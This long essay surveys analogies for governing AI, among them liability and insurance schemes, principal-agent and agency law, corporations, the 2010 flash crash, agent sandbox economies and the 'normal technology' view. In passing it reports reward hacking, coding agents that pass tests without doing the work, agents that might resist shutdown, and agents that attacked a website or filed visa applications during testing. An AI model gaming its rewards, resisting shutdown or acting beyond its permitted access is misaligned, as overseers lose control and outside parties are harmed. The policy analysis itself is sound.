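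Lawmakers could also make auditors liable for careless work. The same 2010 law made rating agencies liable in this way when their ratings appeared in the documents that issuers give investors. The agencies refused to let issuers use their ratings, and new sales of some asset-backed securities stalled because other rules required those documents to include ratings. The SEC soon stopped enforcing that requirement. AI evaluators might also refuse the work, and even if they accepted it, most are small organisations that couldn't pay for a serious mistake.

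### Strict liability and punitive damages

Zuckerberg thinks developers already have enough reason to be careful. He wrote in September 2026 that they would face "significant" liability if their models caused harm, according to MyJoyOnline's *Meta's Zuckerberg says AI labs have enough incentive to build safely*. WSVN's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* reported that Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center also favors liability, putting it first among his remedies, but thinks the public is now bearing the consequences of unsafe decisions.

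American law doesn't yet make clear what an AI developer owes people harmed by its systems. Under the usual rule of negligence, a victim must show that the developer failed to take reasonable care. That is hard to prove in a field without settled practices, and the rule leaves victims to bear the losses from accidents that reasonable care would not have prevented.

Courts apply strict liability to "abnormally dangerous" activities, which are uncommon and remain highly risky even when carried out with reasonable care. If a company uses explosives to clear a building site and the blast damages a neighbour's house, the company pays even if it took every reasonable precaution. This gives the company a reason to look for precautions that no court would have thought to require, and to give up the activity if the expected damage exceeds the benefit.

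The legal scholar Gabriel Weil argues in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that courts should treat the training and deployment of certain advanced AI systems in the same way. Whether courts do so may depend on how they describe the activity. Very few companies train frontier models, but hundreds of millions of people use them, so a developer could argue that AI is in common use.

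Strict liability still fails if the loss is larger than the developer can pay. Weil proposes charging for that risk after smaller accidents. If a model causes limited harm that could easily have been much worse, the court would add punitive damages that reflect the catastrophe the developer risked.

Suppose, using invented figures, that releasing a model carries a 1 in 10,000 chance of a $10 trillion disaster. The expected loss is $1 billion, but the developer would escape most of it because it couldn't pay for such a disaster. The release also carries a 5% chance of a smaller accident. If the court adds $20 billion in punitive damages for the smaller accident, the developer's expected punitive damages are 5% of that, or $1 billion. The developer then has as much reason to avoid the disaster as if it could pay for it in full.

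The award depends on a probability that nobody knows. If the chance of disaster were 1 in 1,000, the right sum would be $200 billion. Constitutional law is another obstacle. The Supreme Court suggested in 2003 that punitive damages should rarely reach ten times the compensation. If the smaller accident did $100 million of damage, a $20 billion award would be 200 times the compensation. A legislature might try to avoid this limit by imposing a civil penalty instead.

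Weil's scheme also assumes that smaller accidents share a cause with the disaster. By blocking certain customer requests, for example, a developer might prevent embarrassing failures and pay less in damages without reducing the chance that a more capable model escapes its control.

### The Price-Anderson Act

Nuclear power is the usual precedent for insuring against catastrophe. In the 1950s, American utilities would not build reactors while a single accident could bankrupt them, and insurers would cover only a small part of the possible loss. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 limited the industry's liability and guaranteed that money would be available up to the limits.

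The Price-Anderson Act channels liability for a nuclear accident to the reactor's operator. Victims can sue other companies, but the operator's insurance pays either way, so they don't have to work out whether a valve maker or a builder was at fault. Operators must carry $500 million of private insurance for each large reactor site. If an accident costs more, the operators of all the large reactors share the excess, paying up to about $166 million per reactor, with a limit of about $25 million per reactor in any one year. With around 95 reactors, the total comes to roughly $16 billion. Liability is capped at that amount, and Congress has promised to decide what to do about larger losses. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission adjusts the shared payments for inflation every five years, most recently in 2023. In 2024 Congress extended the act to the end of 2065.

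If an accident caused $5 billion of damage, the site's insurance would pay $500 million and reactor operators would pay the remaining $4.5 billion, about $47 million per reactor over two years. Every operator therefore has a financial interest in how its competitors run their plants. After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, the industry set up an institute to inspect and rate its members' plants, and the ratings affect what members pay for insurance.

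Cristian Trout applies this precedent to AI in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024). Frontier developers would bear strict, exclusive and capped liability for "Critical AI Occurrences", events that caused or could easily have caused catastrophic losses, and would have to insure against it. Trout expects insurers to act somewhat like regulators by modeling how accidents might happen, monitoring developers and advising them on prevention. Insurers would also lobby for stricter rules, since every accident would cost them money.

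The nuclear liability system makes the company that runs a reactor pay, not the company that designed it. Trout would place liability on AI developers, who are closer to the designers. The difference matters little when a developer runs a model on its own servers, because it is then both designer and operator. But if the developer releases the weights, someone else runs the model and may have removed the safeguards. Holding only the developer liable would give that person less reason to be careful.

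The pool would also be much smaller. If a dozen developers each had to contribute $10 billion after an accident, it would hold $120 billion. But a jailbreak can work on several companies' models at once, so the pool might face its largest claims when its members were least able to contribute. Reactors can share design flaws too, but they don't all run the same software or face the same attacker at the same time.

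### Losses that nobody can pay

Even in nuclear power, liability cover is small compared with the cost of the worst accidents. The Japanese government's estimates of the cost of the 2011 Fukushima disaster exceed $150 billion, roughly nine times the American pool. Japanese law set no cap on the operator's liability, but the company couldn't pay and the state had to rescue it.

This problem is worse for AI. If a developer worth $1 trillion takes a 0.1% risk of causing $10 trillion of damage, the expected harm is $10 billion, but its owners can expect to lose only $1 billion. They have no financial reason to spend $2 billion on removing the risk, although the public would gain $8 billion. After a disaster that killed most of humanity, there might be no courts left to order payment.

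Compulsory insurance gives insurers a reason to prevent losses only up to the amount they can pay. An insurer with $20 billion has no more reason than the developer to worry about losses beyond that. But insurers would have a reason to look for precautions that prevent a $20 billion accident, such as better security for model weights, and these could also prevent a larger one. Like Weil's punitive damages, this works to the extent that moderate accidents and catastrophes have the same causes.

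Trout's *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (2024) proposes making the government the insurer of last resort and charging developers a fee based on the risk they create. Developers would pay the fee before anything went wrong, so they would have a reason to reduce even the risk of harm too large for them to compensate. Trout would set the fee by surveying experts in a way that rewards honest answers, and spend the proceeds on safety research.

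The economist Steven Shavell argued in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984) that liability works better than regulation when companies know more than the state about the risks they create, and worse when they can't pay for the harm. Frontier AI meets both conditions, which makes it hard to choose between the two. A fee set by experts corrects companies' incentives for harms that nobody can pay for, but only if the experts can estimate the risk. The argument for relying on private parties assumes that the state can't estimate it.

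## The AI system itself as an employee, a company or a market

The analogies with auditors, insurers and courts concern the company that develops an AI system, while others describe the system itself. These have become more important since developers began to sell AI agents, which plan and carry out tasks, such as ordering goods or writing software, with little supervision. If an AI agent is like an employee, its user needs ways to instruct and check it. If it is like a company, the state could register it, let it own property and make it pay its debts. If many agents together are like a market, the most useful rules may be those for the place where they interact.

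### An incomplete contract

Shareholders hire a manager who knows the business better than they do, so it is hard for them to tell whether she is running it well. This is an example of the principal-agent problem. A principal (here, the shareholders) delegates work to an agent (the manager) who knows more, which makes it difficult to get the agent to serve the principal's interests. The agent can hide information, such as how hard a job is, or actions, such as how little time she spent on it.

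A complete contract would fix the agent's reward for every action in every situation. Nobody can write one, because people can't foresee every situation, drafting is expensive, and a court can't enforce a term about something it can't observe. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) argues that a reward function, the formula that scores an AI system's behaviour, is incomplete for much the same reasons. OpenAI once rewarded a system for points in a boat-racing game, expecting it to race, but it circled the targets that earned points and never finished. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield regard such gaps as routine and largely unavoidable.

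They use the example of a robot that learns to carry boxes across an empty room. Suppose, with invented figures, that it earns one point per box and that each trip takes 10 seconds in a straight line. Someone then puts a $500 vase in its path, and going round it adds 2 seconds. The robot knocks the vase over, because that earns it 360 points an hour instead of 300. A worker paid $1 a box would go round. Her contract doesn't mention vases either, but law and custom supply the missing term. She knows that her employer could charge her for the damage or dismiss her, and she would probably feel ashamed.

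The designer could subtract 500 points for breaking the vase, but that wouldn't protect a laptop that may be on the floor tomorrow. A penalty for disturbing anything would discourage the robot from moving boxes. Even "never break the vase" is sometimes wrong, for instance if the boxes hold equipment that trauma patients urgently need. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield therefore think AI systems will need some way to consult the norms of the people around them, as the worker does, and don't recommend programming in a list of norms.

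Language models have narrowed this gap since 2018. They are trained on enormous amounts of human writing, so a current model can probably infer that people don't want their vases broken. But the worker also has reasons to avoid breaking them even when that costs her money, and a model's training may not have given it such reasons.

Contract theory suggests that when only some of an agent's tasks can be measured, it may be better to weaken the reward for those tasks, even if it works well on them. A school that pays teachers by their pupils' test scores will get more test preparation and less creative problem-solving, so a fixed salary may work better. Similarly, a developer that rewards a coding agent only for passing automated tests may get software that passes them but doesn't do what the customer wanted. Weakening that reward may help, but a developer competing on benchmark scores would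 find this hard to accept.

### Loyalty, supervision and punishment

Agency law, the rules that courts developed for people who act on behalf of others, also fills gaps in instructions. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2025) applies it to a user who tells an AI agent to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail website within a few months. The instruction doesn't settle when the agent must ask permission or whether it may engage helpers. A human agent can usually appoint a subagent only if she reasonably believes that the principal, the person she acts for, consents, or in an emergency when she can't reach the principal. She also owes a duty of loyalty, so she can't secretly profit from the principal's business or use confidential information for her own purposes.

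The duty of loyalty is useful because a commercial AI agent takes instructions from the user, but the company that built it may profit from what it buys or learns. Kolt discusses a rule that would presume an agent disloyal unless it could explain how its actions served the user. An AI travel agent that always booked one hotel chain would then have to justify the choice.

It is harder to transfer the methods that make human agents keep their duties.

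| Method | Human agent | AI agent |
|---|---|---|
| Incentives | Bonus or share of the profit | Has no need of money unless its designers give it one |
| Monitoring | Performance reviews and audits | May act too fast and too often for people to check |
| Enforcement | Dismissal, fines, prison, disgrace | Shutdown, which may be costly or which the agent may resist |

Incentives also work on motives, but AI agents usually fail because they lack competence. A bonus won't help a customer-service agent that misstates the company's refund policy, as it might help with a chief executive who enriches himself at the shareholders' expense. In early 2025, Kolt saw limited but growing evidence that AI agents pursued interests of their own. Designers could make an agent care about its own money so that fines would deter it, but this would create the conflict of interest that agency law exists to prevent.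 An agent that valued its freedom would have a reason to resist being switched off.

Monitoring is more promising if other AI systems do it, since they can keep up with the agents. Employers already rely on staff to watch one another. But AI monitors may have the same weaknesses as the agents they watch, and people who trust them may stop checking for themselves. Kolt concludes that AI agents need new technical and legal infrastructure, based on visibility into what they do, liability for harm, and inclusivity, which means taking account of people other than the user.

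*Law-following AI*, a related proposal, would have agents refuse illegal instructions even from their principals. Employees are in a similar position, since an accountant who helps with a fraud is still to blame if her boss told her to do it. *Towards Agentic AI Governance* (2026), which reviews this work, objects that it relies heavily on common law and leaves out civil, international, religious and customary law. This is a practical problem when an agent buys from a seller in one country for a customer in another, because it must first determine whose law applies.

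### Companies as superhuman agents

Like an AI system, a company can't go to prison, and it can do things that no individual can. Airbus, for example, routinely designs and builds modern airliners. A large company pursues profit with the knowledge of thousands of people, may outlive its founders, and is good at finding gaps in the rules. In a 2017 talk, the science fiction writer Charles Stross described corporations as very old, very slow AIs. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield remark in passing that Google is "also an artificial agent", and that it responds to public values partly because offending people drives away customers, advertisers and staff.

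On this view, companies are superhuman agents that people have centuries of practice in controlling. Company law requires disclosure and makes directors answerable to the company. Competition law limits how much of a market one company can control, and courts can order a company to pay damages or even dissolve it. Policymakers would extend these controls to AI systems instead of inventing new ones. However, the controls have a mixed record, which can also support pessimism. Tobacco companies misled the public about smoking for decades, and large companies often lobby for weaker rules.

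The usual reply is that companies are made of people. Employees bring their own values to work and can refuse an order, resign or talk to a journalist. An Enron vice-president warned the chairman about the accounts before the company collapsed. Employees also think at human speed. Hiring a thousand more engineers lets a company do more at once, but no one thinks any faster, and its plans are limited to what its people can come up with and understand. Regulators are people too, so they have some chance of keeping up. A company also has an address, assets and directors, so a victim knows whom to sue.

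These differences are large today, but the first two shrink as companies use AI to do more of their own work. A company with ten employees and a million AI agents would have almost nobody to blow the whistle, and could make most of its decisions faster than any regulator could read them. It would still have an address and a bank account, so the law might treat it as an ordinary company even though it had lost much of what made companies controllable.

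### Legal personhood and limited liability

A company is a legal person, so it can own property, sign contracts, and sue or be sued in its own name, but this does not imply that it is conscious. The Institute for Law & AI notes that lawyers can likewise propose partial personhood for AI on practical grounds, such as liability, without making deep moral claims. AI systems are not currently legal persons. According to Kolt, the leading American statement of agency law recognises only individuals, governments and organisations with legal capacity as agents, so an AI agent is not an agent in the legal sense.

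In 2017 the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider making the most sophisticated robots "electronic persons" responsible for the damage they cause. More than 150 experts objected in an open letter the following year, partly because manufacturers might use the new status to escape responsibility. The Commission did not adopt the idea, and Idaho and Utah have since passed laws against legal personhood for AI.

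Limited liability explains the experts' concern. As with a bank, the owners lose only what they put in, and others bear any further losses. Suppose a retailer registers its purchasing agent as a separate company with $50,000, and the agent causes $2 million of damage. The victims get $50,000, while the retailer keeps whatever the agent earned for it in earlier years. With a hundred such companies, the retailer could take a hundred separate risks without endangering its other assets.

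Lawmakers could require each agent's company to hold more capital or buy insurance, and courts sometimes make owners pay when a company is a sham. But lawmakers could instead require the retailer to carry the insurance, which would protect victims equally well without creating a new legal person.

Personhood would make more difference if nobody owned the agent. The legal scholar Shawn Bayern has argued that American law may already permit this. Someone could form a limited liability company, bind it by agreement to follow a program's decisions, and then withdraw, leaving a company with no members. Other scholars doubt that courts would accept the arrangement. If courts did, people harmed by the program could collect from the company's assets. The threat of a lawsuit might not make the program more careful, though, because such threats influence an ordinary company through the people who own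 and run it. A court could also dissolve the company, but anyone with a copy of the program could start it again under another name.

### Large models as social technologies

*Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues, *Science*, 2025) groups large models with writing and print, which let people use information that others have gathered, and with markets, bureaucracies and democracies, which also reorganise that information so that people can coordinate. The paper argues that it is wrong to think of the models as things that pursue goals, like employees or companies.

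A market summarises information through prices. If drought ruins a coffee harvest, the price of coffee rises, and people buy less of it without knowing anything about the weather. A price is a "lossy" summary because it discards most of the detail, as do election results and gross domestic product figures. A large model similarly summarises the text and images it was trained on. Someone who asks a chatbot for help with a job application is dealing indirectly with thousands of earlier applicants, and with the workers who rated the model's answers. Shalizi (2025), one of the four authors, describes language models as a new form of information retrieval more than as minds. On this account, the chatbot's personality is a fictional character, much like the market when people talk about what "the market wants".

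If Farrell and colleagues are right, policymakers should worry less about a model that escapes control and more about who owns it and what its summaries omit. They point out that producers and distributors of information have opposed interests, since each gains when the other's contribution is cheap. A few companies own the largest models, so they may be able to take most of the gains from other people's writing. This supports competition policy and giving writers some bargaining power. Models also tend to be more accurate about common cases than rare ones, which could make culture more uniform. Farrell and colleagues suggest systems in which models with different perspectives debate one another.

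They also compare institutions. Print acquired editors, peer review and libel law, and markets acquired deposit insurance and the SEC. These institutions took sustained effort to create and needed constant revision. Even a good summary can mislead the officials who rely on it. For example, central banks reduced the financial economy to a few variables and paid little attention to housing, where the 2008 crisis was developing. In the same way, a ministry that used a model to summarise public comments on a new rule could miss an unusual but important objection.

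The analogy works better for a model that answers questions than for one that acts. Farrell and colleagues accept that future AI systems may be more like intelligent agents, but deny that simply enlarging current models will produce them. Farrell and Shalizi repeated the point in *AI as Social Technology* (2026), calling it a category error to think that large models are on their way to becoming self-motivated agents. But a system can do harm while pursuing a goal someone else gave it. When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, the company needed to stop them whether or not they had motives of their own.

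Some AI systems do more than reorganise what people have written. *Artificial Intelligence and the New Science of Culture* (2026) discusses a famous move by AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go. AlphaGo had learned the move by playing against itself, and its estimate of the chance that a human would make it was 1 in 10,000. AlphaGo isn't a language model, but developers now also train language models by trial and error on problems with checkable answers, and more of this training makes a model less like a summary of its sources.

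### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

When many AI agents deal with one another, they may literally be buying and selling, so the market is more than an analogy. Financial markets already provide examples of what can happen when automated traders react to each other faster than people can follow.

On 6 May 2010, American share prices were falling amid worries about Greek debt. At 2:32 p.m. Waddell & Reed, an investment firm in Kansas, began selling 75,000 E-Mini contracts, futures that track the S&P 500 share index. The contracts were worth over $4 billion, according to Chilton (2010), one of the futures market's regulators. The firm had set its program to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, "without regard to price or time" (official report, quoted in Mother Jones, 2010).

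That rule created a feedback loop. High-frequency traders, whose algorithms trade within fractions of a second, bought contracts and quickly sold them to one another. This raised the volume without bringing in many lasting buyers, so the program sold faster. If volume doubled from 10,000 to 20,000 contracts a minute, the program would try to sell 1,800 a minute instead of 900. At one point the high-frequency traders exchanged over 27,000 contracts in 14 seconds while adding only about 200 to their combined holdings.

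On May 6, 2010, share indices that had already fallen more than 4% dropped another 5–6% within minutes. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) estimates that the market lost about $1 trillion in 15 minutes. *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), by the futures and securities regulators (the CFTC and SEC), counted over 20,000 trades at prices more than 60% away from their earlier levels. Some shares sold for a penny and others for $100,000. But over 98% of the roughly 2 billion shares traded between 2:40 and 3 p.m. sold within 10% of their 2:40 prices, according to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* (2010). The indices recovered quickly and closed about 3% down.

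People still disagree about the cause. The exchange that handled the futures replied that Waddell & Reed's sale made up less than 9% of trading in the contracts at the time. Chilton thought there was no single culprit. Hammond and colleagues report that later studies found that the high-frequency algorithms did not cause the crash but contributed to it by exploiting temporary imbalances. The episode is therefore better evidence that automated traders can amplify a shock than that they can start one. It also shows that a group of automated traders can behave badly even if none of them is intelligent or malfunctioning.

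### Circuit breakers and sandboxes for AI agents

The fall in the futures market ended after an automatic mechanism paused trading for five seconds, which gave buyers time to return. A rule that halts trading after a sharp price movement is called a circuit breaker. American exchanges had used market-wide breakers since 1988, but the fall in 2010 wasn't deep enough to trigger them. The SEC approved breakers for shares in individual large companies that June and extended them to more companies in September.

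Circuit breakers can also make matters worse. China introduced a market-wide breaker on 4 January 2016 and suspended it four days later, after it had closed the market early twice. Many observers thought investors had rushed to sell before trading stopped. AI agents that knew what would trigger a breaker could also rush to act before it stopped them, and they could do so faster than the investors did.

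Hammond and colleagues suggest similar controls for groups of AI agents in safety-critical settings. Regulators could require agents to pause or return to an earlier strategy when their collective behaviour crosses a threshold. Regulators could also limit how many agents interact, or stagger updates. If a million shopping agents received the same update on the same morning, they might all abandon a supplier at once.

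A crash is only one of the ways in which a group of agents can fail. Hammond and colleagues distinguish three:

- miscoordination, in which agents with the same goal get in each other's way;
- conflict, in which agents with different goals fail to cooperate;
- collusion, in which agents cooperate when they should compete, for example by keeping prices high.

A developer can't rule these out by making each agent serve its user faithfully. Two loyal agents may still come into damaging conflict if their users want the same scarce thing. Most safety tests examine one model at a time, so they would miss this. The danger of correlated mistakes also grows if most agents rely on the same handful of models, much as banks in 2008 had invested in the same mortgages.

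In *Virtual Agent Economies* (2025), Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind consider how to design the market itself. They use the term "sandbox economy" for a set of linked digital markets where agents trade. Its most important feature is its permeability, or how much it and the human economy affect each other. They expect a highly permeable sandbox economy to emerge by accident unless somebody intervenes.

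One way to reduce permeability is to give agents their own currency. Suppose two people's assistants want the same holiday apartment. One assistant gives way, and the other pays it in agent currency, which the first can spend later on a request that matters more to its user. If regulators controlled the exchange of this currency for ordinary money, human savings would have some protection from its collapse. But a completely sealed economy would be useless, because the agents couldn't book a real apartment, so any useful agent economy carries some risk of contagion.

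Tomašev and colleagues also expect "high-frequency negotiation", in which personal assistants bargain with one another far more often than people could. They cite preliminary research in which more capable assistants got better deals for their users. If those assistants also cost more, small advantages repeated thousands of times a day could make rich users steadily richer. A circuit breaker wouldn't prevent this, because the market would be working normally.

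The main difference between AI agents and traders in a financial market is that most agents do not deal through an exchange. In 2010 the E-Mini traded on one exchange that could halt all trading in it at once, prices showed that something was wrong, and the stock exchanges and FINRA could cancel the worst trades afterwards. AI agents can deal with each other through email, websites and company software, where no operator sees the whole network. There may be no single number to watch, and nobody can cancel the theft of a password or the release of private data. A sandbox would supply some of these safeguards, including a place to pause trading. But as Tomašev and colleagues point out, no single company or government controls its permeability. A developer that kept its agents inside a sandbox would put them at a disadvantage if its rivals let theirs trade anywhere.

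## AI as an ordinary general-purpose technology

Most of the comparisons so far are used to propose a new institution for AI, such as an inspection agency, a capital rule or a controlled market for agents. In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) instead compare AI with electricity and the internet, and argue that it needs no exceptional regime. They object to treating AI as a separate species that may soon become superintelligent, but they don't consider it trivial. In a keynote to machine-learning researchers, *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), Narayanan puts AI on the scale of the Industrial Revolution.

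Kapoor and Narayanan's case for seeing AI as a normal technology depends on the number of steps between a better model and a changed society. In software, for example, models first get better at writing code. Companies then turn the models into coding agents, and programmers learn what the agents are good for. Finally, the industry reorganises around them. Narayanan expects this last step to take decades and thinks it has barely begun. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2025) concludes that benefits and risks arise when people deploy AI, not when developers build it. On this view, governments have many chances to intervene and needn't worry so much about how fast the models improve.

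### Forty years from power station to productivity

Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg argued in *General Purpose Technologies* (1995) that a general-purpose technology spreads widely, improves steadily and needs further inventions before people can use it well. Because of this need, the benefits arrive late and firms may invest too little. A better motor makes it worthwhile to design a better lathe, and better lathes increase the demand for motors, but neither inventor collects the other's gains. This is an argument for governments to support training, standards and applied research.

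In a steam-powered factory, one engine turned a long overhead shaft, and belts carried the power down to each machine. Early buyers of electric motors often replaced the engine and kept the shaft. If power was 3% of a factory's costs and the new motor cut the power bill by a third, the owner saved 1% of total costs. Much larger gains came when each machine had its own motor, because owners could then arrange machines in the order of the work, build on a single storey, and stop one machine without stopping the rest.

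Thomas Edison opened his Pearl Street power station in New York in 1882. In 1899 electric motors still provided less than 5% of the mechanical drive in American factories. Their share passed 50% around 1920 and reached 78% in 1929, according to Warren Devine's *From Shafts to Wires* (1983). Paul David's *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990) found that productivity in American manufacturing grew about five percentage points a year faster in the 1920s than in the previous decade. The spread of electric motors could account statistically for roughly half of that acceleration.

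The delay had ordinary causes. Electricity was expensive at first, sound steam-powered buildings were too valuable to scrap, and architects and engineers had to learn new designs. The first cause matters less for AI, because a hospital can use a new model over its existing internet connection on the day of release. But the hospital still has to decide who checks the model's diagnoses and who is responsible for its mistakes.

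Narayanan uses software engineering to show how bottlenecks limit the gains from AI. He estimates that writing and debugging code was perhaps a third of the work, and that the rest was deciding what to build, then testing, delivering and maintaining it. If AI made the coding ten times faster and changed nothing else, a 30-day project would still take 21 days. He would be wrong if AI learned to do the other two-thirds too, because the limit would then disappear.

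### Ding's case for diffusion

The political scientist Jeffrey Ding applies the same economics to great powers in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024). He argues that a country rises by spreading a general-purpose technology through its whole economy, rather than by dominating the newest industries, as a common theory holds. In his account, this spread may take decades and depends more on a broad supply of competent engineers than on a few brilliant ones.

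In the late nineteenth century, Germany led the world in chemicals, but the United States overtook Britain as the leading economy. Ding attributes the American rise to the spread of machine tools and interchangeable parts across industry, helped by widespread training in mechanical engineering. In the 1980s, Japan led in consumer electronics and memory chips, but it did not overtake the United States, which was better at spreading computing through the economy.

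If Ding is right, "whoever wins SI wins" describes the wrong contest. A government worried about China should then put more effort into technical colleges and the use of AI by ordinary firms, and less into reaching some milestone a few months early. Narayanan likewise rejects a Manhattan Project for AI, because he thinks no single capability would bring the economic gains. RAND, the American research organisation, treats building artificial general intelligence, adopting AI across the economy and managing its risks as separate contests.

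Ding's historical cases concern changes in economic power over decades, so someone who expects a six-month lead in AI to produce a decisive advantage in cyberwar could accept all of them and still want to race.

### Control at the point of use

A model asked to write a persuasive email lacks the information to distinguish a marketer from a swindler. But the email provider can see thousands of copies being sent, and the victim's bank can see the unusual transfer. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore want most defences placed close to where the harm occurs, where people know the context.

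Regulating AI by sector fits this approach. The same model might read X-rays, help to drive a lorry and assess loan applications, and the regulators of medicine, roads and banks already know what a dangerous failure looks like. The US Food and Drug Administration had authorised more than 1,000 medical devices that use AI by 2025. Companies that deploy an agent can also limit its powers, for instance by letting it issue refunds only up to $100. Kapoor and Narayanan think that such controls can work even if nobody has made sure that the system's goals are right.

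Kapoor and Narayanan's approach to catastrophic misuse is resilience, which means strengthening society's defences instead of trying to keep a capability from people who would misuse it. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), they call the alternative, non-proliferation, brittle because it relies on a single chokepoint. Like Kahn and Horowitz, they see no physical bottleneck in AI comparable to enriched uranium, and they expect rivals to match frontier capabilities within months.

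Some invented figures illustrate the strength of this argument and its limit. Suppose ten organisations can build a dangerous model, and each independently has a 10% chance of leaking it in a given year. The chance that none of them leaks it is only about 35%. Now suppose attackers must get past three independent defences, each of which stops 70% of attacks, so that 2.7% of attacks succeed. Resilience works best when society can survive the attacks that get through. These defences would be excellent protection against fraud, but if 100 people tried to start a pandemic, two or three would probably succeed.

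Kapoor and Narayanan are open to some restrictions on developers, but they ask for a stronger justification when a measure is based on predicted harm, burdens companies that did not cause the harm, or bypasses normal lawmaking. They regard voluntary testing before release as a mild intervention that could give defenders time to prepare, and export controls on chips as a modest one. They complain that governments see restricting a few AI companies as easier than improving defences throughout society.

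### Clayton's comparison with aviation and the SEC

Jay Clayton made a similar case for relying on existing institutions on 30 September 2026, four days before Trump announced that Clayton would lead the Super Intelligence Force. He told CNBC that the United States had "promoted both aviation and safety at the same time", and that the SEC had promoted both capital formation and investor protection during his time there. Asianet Newsable reported that he also rejected a pause on more advanced models. He argued that consumer-protection and product-liability laws, the Justice Department and other agencies could deal with harms from AI.

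His examples don't fit that argument well, because Congress passed new laws for both industries. Existing law wasn't enough for the older general-purpose technologies either.

| Industry | New law or institution in the US | What it added |
|---|---|---|
| Steamboats | Federal laws of 1838 and 1852 | Boiler inspections, then licences for engineers and pilots |
| Electricity | State utility commissions, notably from 1907 | Control of prices and service |
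| Aviation | Air Commerce Act of 1926 | Certificates for aircraft and licences for pilots |
| Securities | Laws of 1933 and 1934 | Disclosure before public sale, and the SEC |

A manufacturer needs a federal certificate for a new type of airliner before airlines can put it into service. An equivalent rule for AI would require approval before release, which would go far beyond existing law.

Aviation also shows the risk in making one agency responsible for both promoting an industry and keeping it safe. The Federal Aviation Administration used to have both duties. After a ValuJet crash killed 110 people in 1996, critics accused the agency of being too close to the airlines, and Congress removed its duty to promote the industry. Congress had split the Atomic Energy Commission in 1974 for a similar reason. The country can promote an industry and its safety at the same time, but this is easier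 to defend when different officials are responsible for each. Clayton's group has to address threats from AI while also preventing overregulation and keeping America in the lead.

Since taking charge, Clayton has emphasized developers' responsibility more. On 17 October, according to MeriTalk, he said of AI products that break into websites, "If your product does that, you are responsible". He was considering compulsory incident reports, which would go further than leaving victims to sue. The task force must also recommend how the government can respond under its existing authority, according to Townhall's *President Trump Names Jay Clayton As AI Czar* (2026).

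The Justice Department's own task force, announced on 5 November, will coordinate criminal and civil cases involving AI, write guidance on prosecutions and work with Clayton's task force, according to National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026). News reports up to early December mention no formal finding by Clayton's task force on whether existing law is enough.

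The courts have given his position some support. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let a mother bring product-liability claims against Character.AI over the design of its chatbot. But a lawsuit comes after the harm, and several members of Congress think the present law is too weak. A bipartisan group of senators wants civil and criminal liability for the makers and users of advanced models (Law360, *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*). A House Democrat has drafted a bill that would make it easier for victims to sue developers (Law360, *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*). Rubenstein argues that the states should protect their citizens unless Congress acts (*The Myth of Inevitability*, 2026).

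Someone could accept Narayanan and Kapoor's whole view of AI and still want new statutes, so their essay doesn't settle this dispute. A review in the legal journal Jotwell points out that their argument against drastic measures doesn't extend to laws on present harms such as deepfakes and misinformation.

### Where the likeness to electricity breaks down

AI differs from electricity in three ways, and each casts doubt on a particular step in the argument for treating AI as an ordinary general-purpose technology. An AI agent can pursue a goal through steps nobody specified, its developer can run thousands of copies of it at once, and AI now helps build its successors.

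The claim that risks arise at deployment is the easiest to test. MeriTalk reported that Anthropic's agents submitted 20 incomplete visa applications on the State Department's website during testing between May and August 2026. The harm was small, but it occurred outside the company before any customer was involved. A defender of the normal view can reply that Anthropic needed ordinary precautions, such as blocking the agents' access to live websites. That is reasonable, but the developer would have to take those precautions in its own laboratory, where sector regulators have no presence.

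Kapoor and Narayanan accept that attackers can misuse AI without waiting for slow organisational adoption, so their case on security rests on whether AI helps attackers or defenders more. The journalist Derek Thompson finds their economic argument persuasive but not their security argument. In their summary, he objects that AI can develop dangerous abilities that even its developers don't expect, which makes past technologies a poor guide and justifies restrictions on what companies may release.

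The deepest disagreement is over recursive self-improvement. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* predicts it within two to ten years and says it would make current estimates of AI's limits irrelevant. Narayanan replies that an AI system wouldn't become superintelligent or transform the economy just by building its own successor. For example, a new medicine may need 10 to 15 years of clinical trials no matter how clever its designer is. He also expects self-improvement to help most with tasks whose results a computer can check, such as making a model faster, and least with creative work.

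The example of medicine is good evidence against sudden abundance but weaker evidence against sudden danger, because someone who uses AI to break into a power company doesn't have to wait for anything like a clinical trial. Kapoor and Narayanan concede that they are more likely to be wrong if recursive self-improvement is achieved, and Amodei wrote in September 2026 that such self-improvement was starting.

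Another objection concerns work. *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer* says that when machines replaced muscle, people moved to work that used their brains, and asks what will be left if machines replace brains too. Narayanan compares the knowledge worker of the future to a crane operator, who leaves the lifting to the machine but stays in control. He doesn't think this will happen automatically. He calls a future in which AI systems own and run companies dystopian, even if the systems are well behaved, and says that preventing it will take policy and politics. Electricity could never run a company, so the analogy seems to offer no precedent for the policy he wants.

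### Adoption figures that support both sides

Kapoor and Narayanan argue that "deployment is not diffusion". A company can offer a feature to everyone at once, but its availability doesn't show how many people use it, or for what. Almost a year after ChatGPT gained "thinking" models, which work through a problem before answering, fewer than 1% of its users tried one on a given day. Kapoor and Narayanan are responding to the claim that AI is spreading faster than any earlier technology, which many people support by pointing out that ChatGPT reached 100 million users in about two months.

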